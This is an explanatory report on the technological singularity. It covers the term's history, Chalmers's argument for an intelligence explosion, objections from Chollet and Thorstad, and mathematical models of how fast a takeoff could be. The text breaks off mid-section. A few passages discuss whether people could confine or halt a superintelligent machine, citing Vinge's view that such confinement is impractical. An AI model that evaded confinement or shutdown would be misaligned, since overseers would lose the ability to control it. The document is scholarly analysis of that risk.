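# The technological singularity: would machine intelligence arrive suddenly, and could anyone stop it?

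## What is the technological singularity, and what do its proponents claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence by so much that nobody can use the past to predict human affairs. Most versions of the idea rest on a feedback loop in which people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving machines would grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate for long enough to cause a break in human history. Some proponents add that the break is only decades away, or that no law or government can prevent it. People who argue about the singularity are often arguing about different claims.

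### The history of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry. Physicists' models predict such a point at the centre of a black hole. The Long Now Foundation adds that light and everything else vanish into the region around that centre, and cites Stephen Hawking's remark that the ability to predict the future breaks down there. So when people began applying the word to technology, it already suggested both a curve that shoots upwards and a place that nobody can see into.

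The term "singularity" comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the century's leading mathematicians, published the year after his death. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and of changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers have often quoted these words as von Neumann's own, but they are Ulam's paraphrase. The passage doesn't mention thinking machines, and the sentence just before it is about von Neumann's fear that civilisation might one day stop valuing abstract science.

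Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so he expected an intelligence explosion to follow. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage sometimes omit that condition. Good put the machine's value to the world at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth of the economist J. M. Keynes, but was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative.

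Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints his recollection that he first used the term on a panel in 1982, along with a passage from the short piece he then wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In that piece he compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained, partly as a writer, that an author who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Ten years later, he gave the idea its best-known statement at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted both Ulam and Good, and noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge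 saw the essence of the singularity as the creation of minds greater than human ones.

In his popular book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil returned to a meaning closer to von Neumann's. In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a period of years, rather than an instant, in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life, while people merge with their machines.

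### Three ideas under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, was irritated by the confusion and sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a mild claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, in which no single machine brings about the singularity. This school holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In the strong version, the curves of progress are smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see some twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He conceded that growth rates will stay finite and that the curve will look vertical only to people who have not enhanced themselves.

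Vinge's school holds that no one can predict what will happen after the singularity, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as a greater mind to know what it would do. In the same way, you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. But even a poor player can predict that Deep Blue will win, which weakens the comparison. Vinge was also inconsistent about how much could be known. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, he called things "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity, yet he spent several pages of the 1993 essay on what might happen then, from human extinction to humanlike minds that do narrow jobs inside larger ones.

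The intelligence explosion school, in which Yudkowsky places Good and himself, argues that because intelligence produces technology, a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads to an average of more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process continues like a nuclear chain reaction until it reaches physical limits.

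Yudkowsky observed that the mild claims support one another but the strong ones contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. The forecaster would then be claiming to see past Vinge's horizon and assuming that superhuman engineers would work no faster than human ones.

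The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's mechanism, the intelligence explosion, as the core sense of the word. This is a stronger claim than loose talk of rapid change, but weaker than the strict mathematical sense, in which speed and intelligence would go to infinity. The rest of this report is mainly about the intelligence explosion, and "singularity" without qualification means that. It is also the easiest of the three senses to test, because a mechanism has parts and an opponent can point to the part that would fail.

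### Yardsticks

Words such as "superintelligent" are of little use without a scale, and Chalmers supplied one with three marks:

| Term | Yardstick |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI (Chalmers writes simply "AI") | At least as intelligent as an average human |
| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human |
| Superintelligence, or AI++ | At least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse |

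The scale works only if intelligence can be compared across very different systems, which many researchers dispute. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine that gives superintelligent answers counts as superintelligent whether or not it is conscious. He also separated intelligence from speed, so a human mind running at a million times normal speed stays at human level on his scale, however much work it does. Vinge drew a similar line between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

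Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This could involve one program that rewrites its own code, a machine that designs its successor, or a large population of AI systems working as researchers to train the next model. Chalmers noted that in principle the loop need not begin at human level. A much less intelligent system could start it if it were good enough at improving systems like itself, though he thought it unclear whether any such system exists.

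The loop can also involve hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes loops in which AI improves AI software, improves chip designs, or produces more chips. They differ mainly in how long improvements take to have an effect. Better software takes effect as soon as someone has trained a new model, while more chips require new factories. Forethought therefore expects AI to take over the software work first and chip production last, and treats an explosion from software alone as one possibility among several.

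### Vinge's four routes

Artificial intelligence is only one way to get a mind greater than a human one. Vinge listed four, and took their number as a further reason for confidence that at least one would succeed:

- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer may become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
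- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the biological route does not depend on better computer hardware. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. He suspected that it was a much easier route than pure AI, because humans have already evolved solutions to the hardest problems. He thought that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but came to doubt it because amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite".

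Chalmers suspected that brain enhancement would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because a brain with implants still has a biological core that limits its speed and perhaps its architecture. His argument gives a reason to expect computers to overtake the other routes, even if enhancement comes first. Most of the later argument concerns machines.

### Six separate claims

The singularity is at least six predictions, though its proponents tend to present it as one. Evidence about one of them may be irrelevant to another.

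1. An intelligence explosion is possible: machines could go on designing better machines through enough generations to leave human intelligence far behind.
2. It would be sudden. In an essay of 2008 that Gizmodo excerpted, Vinge imagined a research group whose experiment at last comes right and transforms the world within hours, an event that he and others call a hard takeoff.
3. It is near, meaning decades away and not centuries. In 1993 Vinge said that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* gives Kurzweil's date as about 2045.
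4. It does not depend on simulating brains. Broderick, in *Excerpts from The Spike*, reports how Vinge answered the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that living neurons exploit quantum effects beyond the reach of ordinary computers. If they do, said Vinge, engineers can master that trick as well. It may take them extra decades.
5. Nobody can prevent it. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because whoever forbids an advance in automation merely hands it to a competitor.
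6. Nobody could halt it once it had begun. Vinge thought it "intrinsically impractical" to confine a mind that thinks far faster than its keepers.

The claims about prevention and halting are different, though they sound alike. To prevent a superhuman machine from being built, governments would have to restrain companies, laboratories and one another, whereas to halt one, people would have to overcome the machine itself. A good record of arms control would therefore be relevant to prevention, but it would be little evidence about whether anyone could switch off a superintelligence.

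Vinge came close to holding all six in 1993, but hardly anyone else of note has. Chalmers, who judged the explosion plausible, wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than one half. He also did not think the explosion was inevitable. He coined the term "defeater" for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or active prevention. He considered a lack of motivation the most likely, since either people or the machines might decide not to continue. He cautioned that active prevention might not succeed indefinitely.

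According to Vinge, Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman intelligences would soon be available but argued that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely.

Kurzweil kept the claim that the singularity is near but largely dropped the claim that it would be sudden. He told a parable about a lake where lily pads double in number every few days. They cover less than one per cent of the water when the owner leaves on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The owner is shocked, though the pads have grown at the same proportional rate throughout. Kurzweil thought most people were not watching technology's growth, and even smooth growth can feel like an explosion to someone who hasn't been watching it.

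Good was more cautious than Vinge about brains. He wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires people to understand "more about the human brain or human thought or both", and he built much of his paper on a theory of how groups of neurons store memory and meaning. This requirement is weaker than simulating a brain. He estimated that a neuron-by-neuron copy of a whole man would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would pay for it. He still thought the machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century.

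The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected an intelligence explosion but declined to predict when it would happen. Its staff suspected that AI was a software problem that required new insight, and extrapolating Moore's law cannot predict when such insight will come. They also refused to forecast whether the explosion would go well or badly, reasoning that if the outcome were already fixed, there would be no point in trying to intervene.

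Even Vinge wrote of the singularity in 1993, "Well, maybe it won't happen at all," and described what people would then see. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In his scenario, progress in chips would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the runaway would never start. Vinge lists a 2007 talk on the same possibility in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. His claim about prevention is therefore conditional, and someone who thinks superhuman machines are impossible can accept it without contradiction.

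## Why would machines that design machines lead to an explosion of intelligence?

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a single paragraph. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpasses everyone at such work could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he didn't explain why the improvement would continue from one machine to the next. Chalmers later supplied the reasoning. People designed the first such machine, so it can't be more intelligent than the best machine they can design. But it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any they can, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The new machine is also a better designer than the one that designed it, so the reasoning applies again. The argument for an explosion also depends on how much better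 each machine is than the last, which this reasoning doesn't establish.

Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money, but he thought that if engineers could build it at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no calculation to support that figure. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that even a selfish machine could keep acquiring new equipment until it had improved itself beyond recognition.

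### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers restructured the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for machine intelligence at human level, "AI+" for intelligence above that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. Absent defeaters, AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
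3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.

Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence before too long unless something prevents it. He kept the dates loose on purpose, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

Even loose dates make a difference. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers said that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, so three centuries would add 90 points. That might produce people at the level of AI+, but nothing like the gap between a human and a mouse. He saw little reason to expect economic and cultural growth to produce such a gap within centuries either.

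Chalmers included the words "absent defeaters" because his premises concern what intelligent systems are able to do, and a disaster or a lack of motivation may keep a system from doing it. He avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, since his conclusion would then amount to little more than the claim that there will be a singularity unless there isn't. His argument is wrong if machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, but it stands if they are able to and a defeater stops them. Shortages are a borderline case, because a lack of energy could count as either bad luck or a lack of ability. He noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, though he expected the foreseeable supply of energy to last for many generations of AI+.

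Chalmers supports the premise that there will be AI by arguing that people could create it by emulating a brain or imitating evolution. A later section examines both routes.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers argued that they will use an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he noted that doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't extendible either, because improving the method only makes the copy more accurate. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, because engineers can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or the way they select among variants. If the first AI were a copied brain, Chalmers expected it to help researchers find an extendible method.

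An opponent of this premise could argue that human intelligence is the highest possible, or that people's ability to create intelligence happens to stop exactly at their own level. Chalmers found neither very plausible. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that designers would need complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology to build something more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers replied that learning and evolution can produce a system that its makers don't fully understand. Progress since then supports Chalmers, because engineers train today's language models without a full theory of how the models work.

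For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers used mathematical induction, in which one proves a first case, proves that each case brings about the next, and concludes that they all hold. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system in the series is the work of the one before and exceeds it by at least δ. The argument then goes:

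1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁. (This is true by definition.)
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, it will create an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If the series goes on in this way, it will eventually reach superintelligence.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of ever smaller gains approaches a limit. Chalmers pointed out that every gain in his series is at least δ, so the gains can't dwindle to nothing. This doesn't help his argument much, because McDermott can still doubt that each system will manage to create a successor better by the full δ. Chalmers accepted that this was the real question.

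### The proportionality thesis

To explain why machines that design machines would lead to an explosion of intelligence, Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate or greater increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, if one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design must be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

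Chalmers uses a hundred times human intelligence as an illustration of superintelligence. If every generation gains 10 per cent, the forty-ninth reaches that level, since the logarithm of 100 to the base 1.1 is 48.3. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. If the gains are 10 per cent, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never passes about 21 per cent. The table adds two cases in between, in which each gain is slightly smaller than the last.

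| Size of the gains | Intelligence after 10 generations (start = 1) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | No limit; passes 100 at generation 49 |
| 10%, then each gain 98% of the last | 2.4 | Passes 100 at generation 144; levels off near 131 |
| 10%, then each gain 95% of the last | 2.2 | Levels off near 7 |
| 10%, then each gain half the last | 1.2 | Levels off near 1.21 |

The argument does not need the word "always" in the thesis. In the second row the thesis is false, yet intelligence still rises more than a hundredfold. Chalmers noted that the thesis need hold only for some type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. But the gains can shrink only slightly from one generation to the next. If each gain is 95 per cent of the one before, the process ends at about seven times human intelligence.

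It would also be hard to tell from the early generations how the process will end. After ten rounds, the machines would be 2.6 times as intelligent as at the start if the thesis held, and 2.2 times as intelligent if they were going to level off at seven times their starting intelligence.

Gains without limit are also one of two conditions for a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, where a curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The other, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that the generations must get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. That condition concerns speed, the subject of the next section.

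A further difficulty is that a percentage gain in intelligence depends on the scale. Chalmers conceded that for almost any scale on which his argument works, there will be another on which it fails. Suppose machines score 100, 110, 121 and so on, rising by 10 per cent each time. An examiner could instead record the logarithm of each score, giving 2.00, 2.04, 2.08 and so on. The machines are just as able, but their percentage gains now shrink with each generation, and by the time the original score has risen a hundredfold, the new one has only doubled. Chalmers answered that the scale must fit people's intuitive sense of how intelligent things are. This is reasonable, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one machine is 10 or 5 per cent more intelligent than another.

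### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Some critics doubt that any such scale exists. Psychologists who study human intelligence often speak of a general factor, *g*, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Opponents consider *g* a statistical artefact. Even if it is real in people, abilities that go together in a human brain may not go together in a machine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that any measure people invent will be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about.

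François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, attacked the whole idea of general intelligence in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published the same year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The reply quotes the essay at length under the title *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky aimed only to show that Chollet's arguments against an explosion fail, not to prove that one will happen.

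Chollet, as quoted by Yudkowsky, wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He argued that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. In support he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that the theorem was trivial and that he was "profoundly annoyed" to see anyone draw conclusions about AI from it. The argument is flawed because most possible problems are patternless noise, on which no method can do well, whereas the real world is full of patterns.

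Yudkowsky illustrated this with coins. A program that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads after M heads and N tails at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads about a two-thirds chance. Within a couple of hundred flips of the 73 per cent coin, it does almost as well as the first program, and it can learn the bias of any other coin too. A person is more general still. If the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person sees the pattern and predicts every flip. So the theorem doesn't prevent one method from being more general than another, even though none is best at everything. But the example doesn't supply a scale on which to measure a 10 per cent gain.

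Chollet also questioned whether intelligence resides in the brain. If brains were what mattered, he wrote, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them tell us little about how far intelligence can go. By the same reasoning, someone could conclude that no human would ever walk on the Moon because even the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets.

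Chollet also argued that no individual could build a superhuman AI. In his view, civilisation will build it, with its books, computers and countless workers, so a single AI will be no more able than a single person to create something greater than itself. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which needed only three days of playing against itself to surpass what people had learned about the game over many generations. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games and know for certain who won each one. An AI that designs its successor has to train and test each candidate, which takes far more time and computing power than a game of Go, and a test may not show which candidate is better. A machine can therefore overtake a whole civilisation at some tasks, but it is unclear whether designing AI is one of them.

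Chollet's best point may be that people's ability to design AI comes mostly from their tools and institutions. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. Today's engineers can build computers and Roman engineers could not, but hardly anyone would attribute this to better brains.

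Yudkowsky asked in reply what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with computers to work on but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might be fifty times faster, and concluded that brains must be a bottleneck after all. That seems right, but his guess also implies that progress would speed up much less than thinking. This doesn't refute the proportionality thesis, because speed isn't the same as intelligence. It does suggest that even a believer in the explosion expects the rest of the research process to limit how much a faster mind could speed up progress.

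Chollet, one of the best-known critics of the intelligence explosion, still thinks people can compare the intelligence of machines in at least one useful way. In 2019 he proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. He also created a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which he described on the Dwarkesh Podcast as "a kind of IQ test for machine intelligence". He designed the puzzles so that memorised facts would be of little help.

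### An explosion without "intelligence"

Chalmers had already offered a way around the dispute. His argument works for any capacity that does what he needs intelligence to do, so he replaced the word "intelligence" with two letters, G and H. G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is another capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough.

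Write G(x) for the amount of G that a system x has, and G′(x) for the largest amount that x could give to a system it creates. Two assumptions are needed for G to explode:

- People can create a system with more G than they have themselves. Suppose that it has δ times as much, where δ is now a ratio greater than 1.
- A system with δ times as much G as another also has at least δ times as much G′.

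The new system then has at least δ times people's ability to create G. Since people could create that system, it can create one with at least δ times its own G, and that system can do the same. Unless defeaters intervene, G is at least δⁿ times the human level after n rounds. The link between G and H can be much looser. If a hundredfold rise in H required a thousandfold rise in G, the process would need 73 generations instead of 49, with G rising 10 per cent in each.

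Chalmers's example of G is programming ability. He thought it reasonable to expect that people can create systems that program better than they do, and that those systems can create still better ones. Programming ability is easier to test than "intelligence", because anyone can check whether a program works, but it may not satisfy the second assumption. Engineers make AI programmers by training them, which takes data and computing power as well as good code. A machine could therefore become a much better programmer without becoming proportionately better at producing programmers.

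An explosion in programming ability might not spread to other capacities. Chalmers listed several that people care about, including the capacity to do science, create weapons, bring about world peace and be happy. He noted that many or most of them don't amplify themselves, so they will explode only if they are tied to one that does. Science seems fairly closely tied to programming, because so much research consists of writing software to analyse data or simulate a process, but better programming can't make cells grow faster.

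Chalmers suggested that skill at design could lead to other capacities indirectly. It may not make a system happy, but it could help the system create happy systems. Persuasion might work the same way, since an expert programmer that isn't persuasive could still build a program and train it on which messages change people's minds. Wisdom is harder, because Chalmers expected it to go along with intelligence less closely than calculation does, and because it would be difficult to train a machine to be wise when people disagree about which answers are wise. He called the strength of these ties an open question but suspected they would be strong enough to make any explosion an interesting one.

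### What is the evidence for proportionality?

Replacing intelligence with G removes a doubtful word, but the argument still needs its second assumption about G, the proportionality thesis. Chalmers defended it briefly. He thought that a 10 per cent increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a gain of much more than 10 per cent in the next generation. As evidence, he wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing, the pioneer of computing, and an average human is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average human designs nothing of importance.

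The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises two objections to this example. One is that it covers only the early days of computing, a very favourable period in which researchers had not yet made the easy discoveries or run into bottlenecks. Sceptics can readily accept that the thesis held then, but they deny that it will keep holding through many rounds of self-improvement. This matters because, as the table above shows, a process that ends at seven times human intelligence can look much like an explosion for the first ten generations.

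Thorstad's other objection is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design computers. Chalmers could reply that he meant design skill, in line with his version about G. Thorstad anticipated this reply and argued that the example would then fail for two reasons. Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, so they can't show that design skill passes from a designer to its product in growing amounts. It's also odd to call Turing's advantage in design skill over an average person small, when the best evidence of that skill is what he designed.

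Both objections succeed against the example, but they don't show that the thesis is false, and Thorstad didn't claim that they did. He argued that the claim of sustained accelerating growth is extraordinary and that its defenders haven't supplied the strong evidence it requires. A later section covers his general reasons for expecting growth to slow. He was more generous than Chollet about the meaning of intelligence, and granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence.

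Chalmers reported that a teacher in the audience at a Berkeley talk suggested a parody of Good's argument. If we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, although teachers have been training teachers for thousands of years. Chalmers thought the parody probably fails because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and because the human brain can absorb only so much. A defender of Good can say that engineers can enlarge a machine but not a pupil. But the parody has the same logical form as Good's argument, so that form can't be what makes the argument convincing, and its defenders need facts about how AI systems improve.

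Chalmers said much the same about his own argument. He was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, and thought that the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on it. As a fallback, he suggested that even if machines came close to the limits of intelligence, greater speed and numbers could have much the same effect. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a being might be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, or even mice.

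Recent replies to Thorstad also tend to retreat to weaker claims. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue has much better support, faces less compelling objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend strong growth assumptions, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but it finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' abilities in ways that matter for safety.

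This weaker claim is easier to defend because it no longer requires a hundredfold gain in intelligence. A process that stalled at seven times human intelligence would fall short of Chalmers's superintelligence, but it could still transform the world if it reached that level in months rather than centuries.

The fallback to greater numbers also needs a proportionality assumption. Davidson and his co-author assume by default that the number of AI researchers grows in line with effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software), and they treat these researchers much like human ones. When the co-author announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that identical copies are worth less than different people, who bring different ideas and training. The co-author replied by imagining that a laboratory could duplicate Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could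 retrain and come up with new ideas, while a laboratory hiring ordinary people would get weaker candidates as it hired more of them. The commenter accepted that a few extra Avas would add about as much as the first, but said a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", because they would all share her blind spots and nobody would notice them.

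## How sudden could it be?

If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. That is about half a century at one generation a year, or seven weeks at one a day. Forecasts also vary widely. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge expected the runaway to outpace every earlier technical revolution, and pointed to a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1998) put the singularity between one hour and one year after the arrival of a machine with superhuman scientific ability, while Chalmers allowed decades.

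### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity rises. The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow by 10 per cent a year.

| Year (t) | Linear: 1 + t/10 | Exponential: e^(t/10) | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 − t/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
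| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | No finite value |

The exponential quantity doubles every 6.9 years, so it never reaches infinity. The hyperbolic quantity doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and so on, so it reaches infinity after ten years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

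The AI researcher Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which never produces a mathematical singularity. Exponential growth can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold.

Hyperbolas sometimes fit historical data, at least for a while. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model in which the world's population grew hyperbolically and reached infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

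### The speed explosion

The best-known argument for a singularity in the strict sense needs machines to become faster but not more intelligent. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that the researchers who design them are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

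2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the total is S, the terms after the first add up to half of S, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. The computers would therefore be infinitely fast after four years.

Yudkowsky made the argument in a few lines on the Extropians mailing list, and Hanson (1996) quoted them in his reply. The argument depends on computer power doubling every two "subjective" years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them.

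The idea is older. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used slower figures and let the number of researchers grow instead of their speed. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve in two once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Let c be the size of the computer-science community, machines included, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be yearly spending on artificial scientists. Then:

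- dc/dt = R × x, so the community grows by as many machines as the money will buy.
- d(ln x)/dt = k × c, so a larger community raises x by a larger percentage each year. Solomonoff set k at 0.1733, which doubles x every four years when c is 1.

Together these give dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R. The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic. If each year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, c reaches infinity (the singularity) after 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and at a hundredth it takes 21.5 years, less than five times as long as at full spending.

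Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In 1998 Yudkowsky also backed away from his own version, calling it an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible scenario, since nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever. He still considered it pessimistic, because it left out any gain in intelligence.

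### The fast-thinking dog

Hanson began his 1996 reply to Yudkowsky by remarking that "computer power does not equal smartness". Vinge made a similar point when he asked about a speeded-up dog's mind. Walsh adapts the example, saying that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

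Another subscriber to the Extropians list replied to Hanson the same day that the speed explosion starts from machines about as intelligent as people, so speed alone is enough from then on. That seems right, if incomplete. More speed would not enable a dog to design a computer, but people already design them, and a faster person could do it sooner.

Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind is a better objection to calling the result superintelligence. Chalmers's scale doesn't count speed as intelligence, so the four-year series of doublings would end with an unlimited quantity of human-level thought. That might be enough to discover a better kind of mind, and Vinge allowed that a dog might do more if someone cleverly rewired its brain before speeding it up. But the rewiring is a separate achievement, and we can't use the doublings to predict when it would happen.

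Solomonoff also suspected that a machine with n times the capacity of a scientist would be much more than n times as productive. Two scientists who communicate well achieve far more than two who work apart, but speech limits how much they can share. The parts of one large machine would have access to one another's ideas in full detail. He offered this argument as an afterthought and gave no evidence for it.

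### The standard model

Hanson also told Yudkowsky that he would need a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles every two subjective years. Researchers may find each doubling harder than the last, in which case thinking faster only helps them keep up. To allow for this, recent work borrows a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. With A for the capability of AI and R for research effort, the model is:

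growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because twice as many researchers usually achieve less than twice as much, since they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β is above zero because researchers make the easy discoveries first, which economists call "fishing out".

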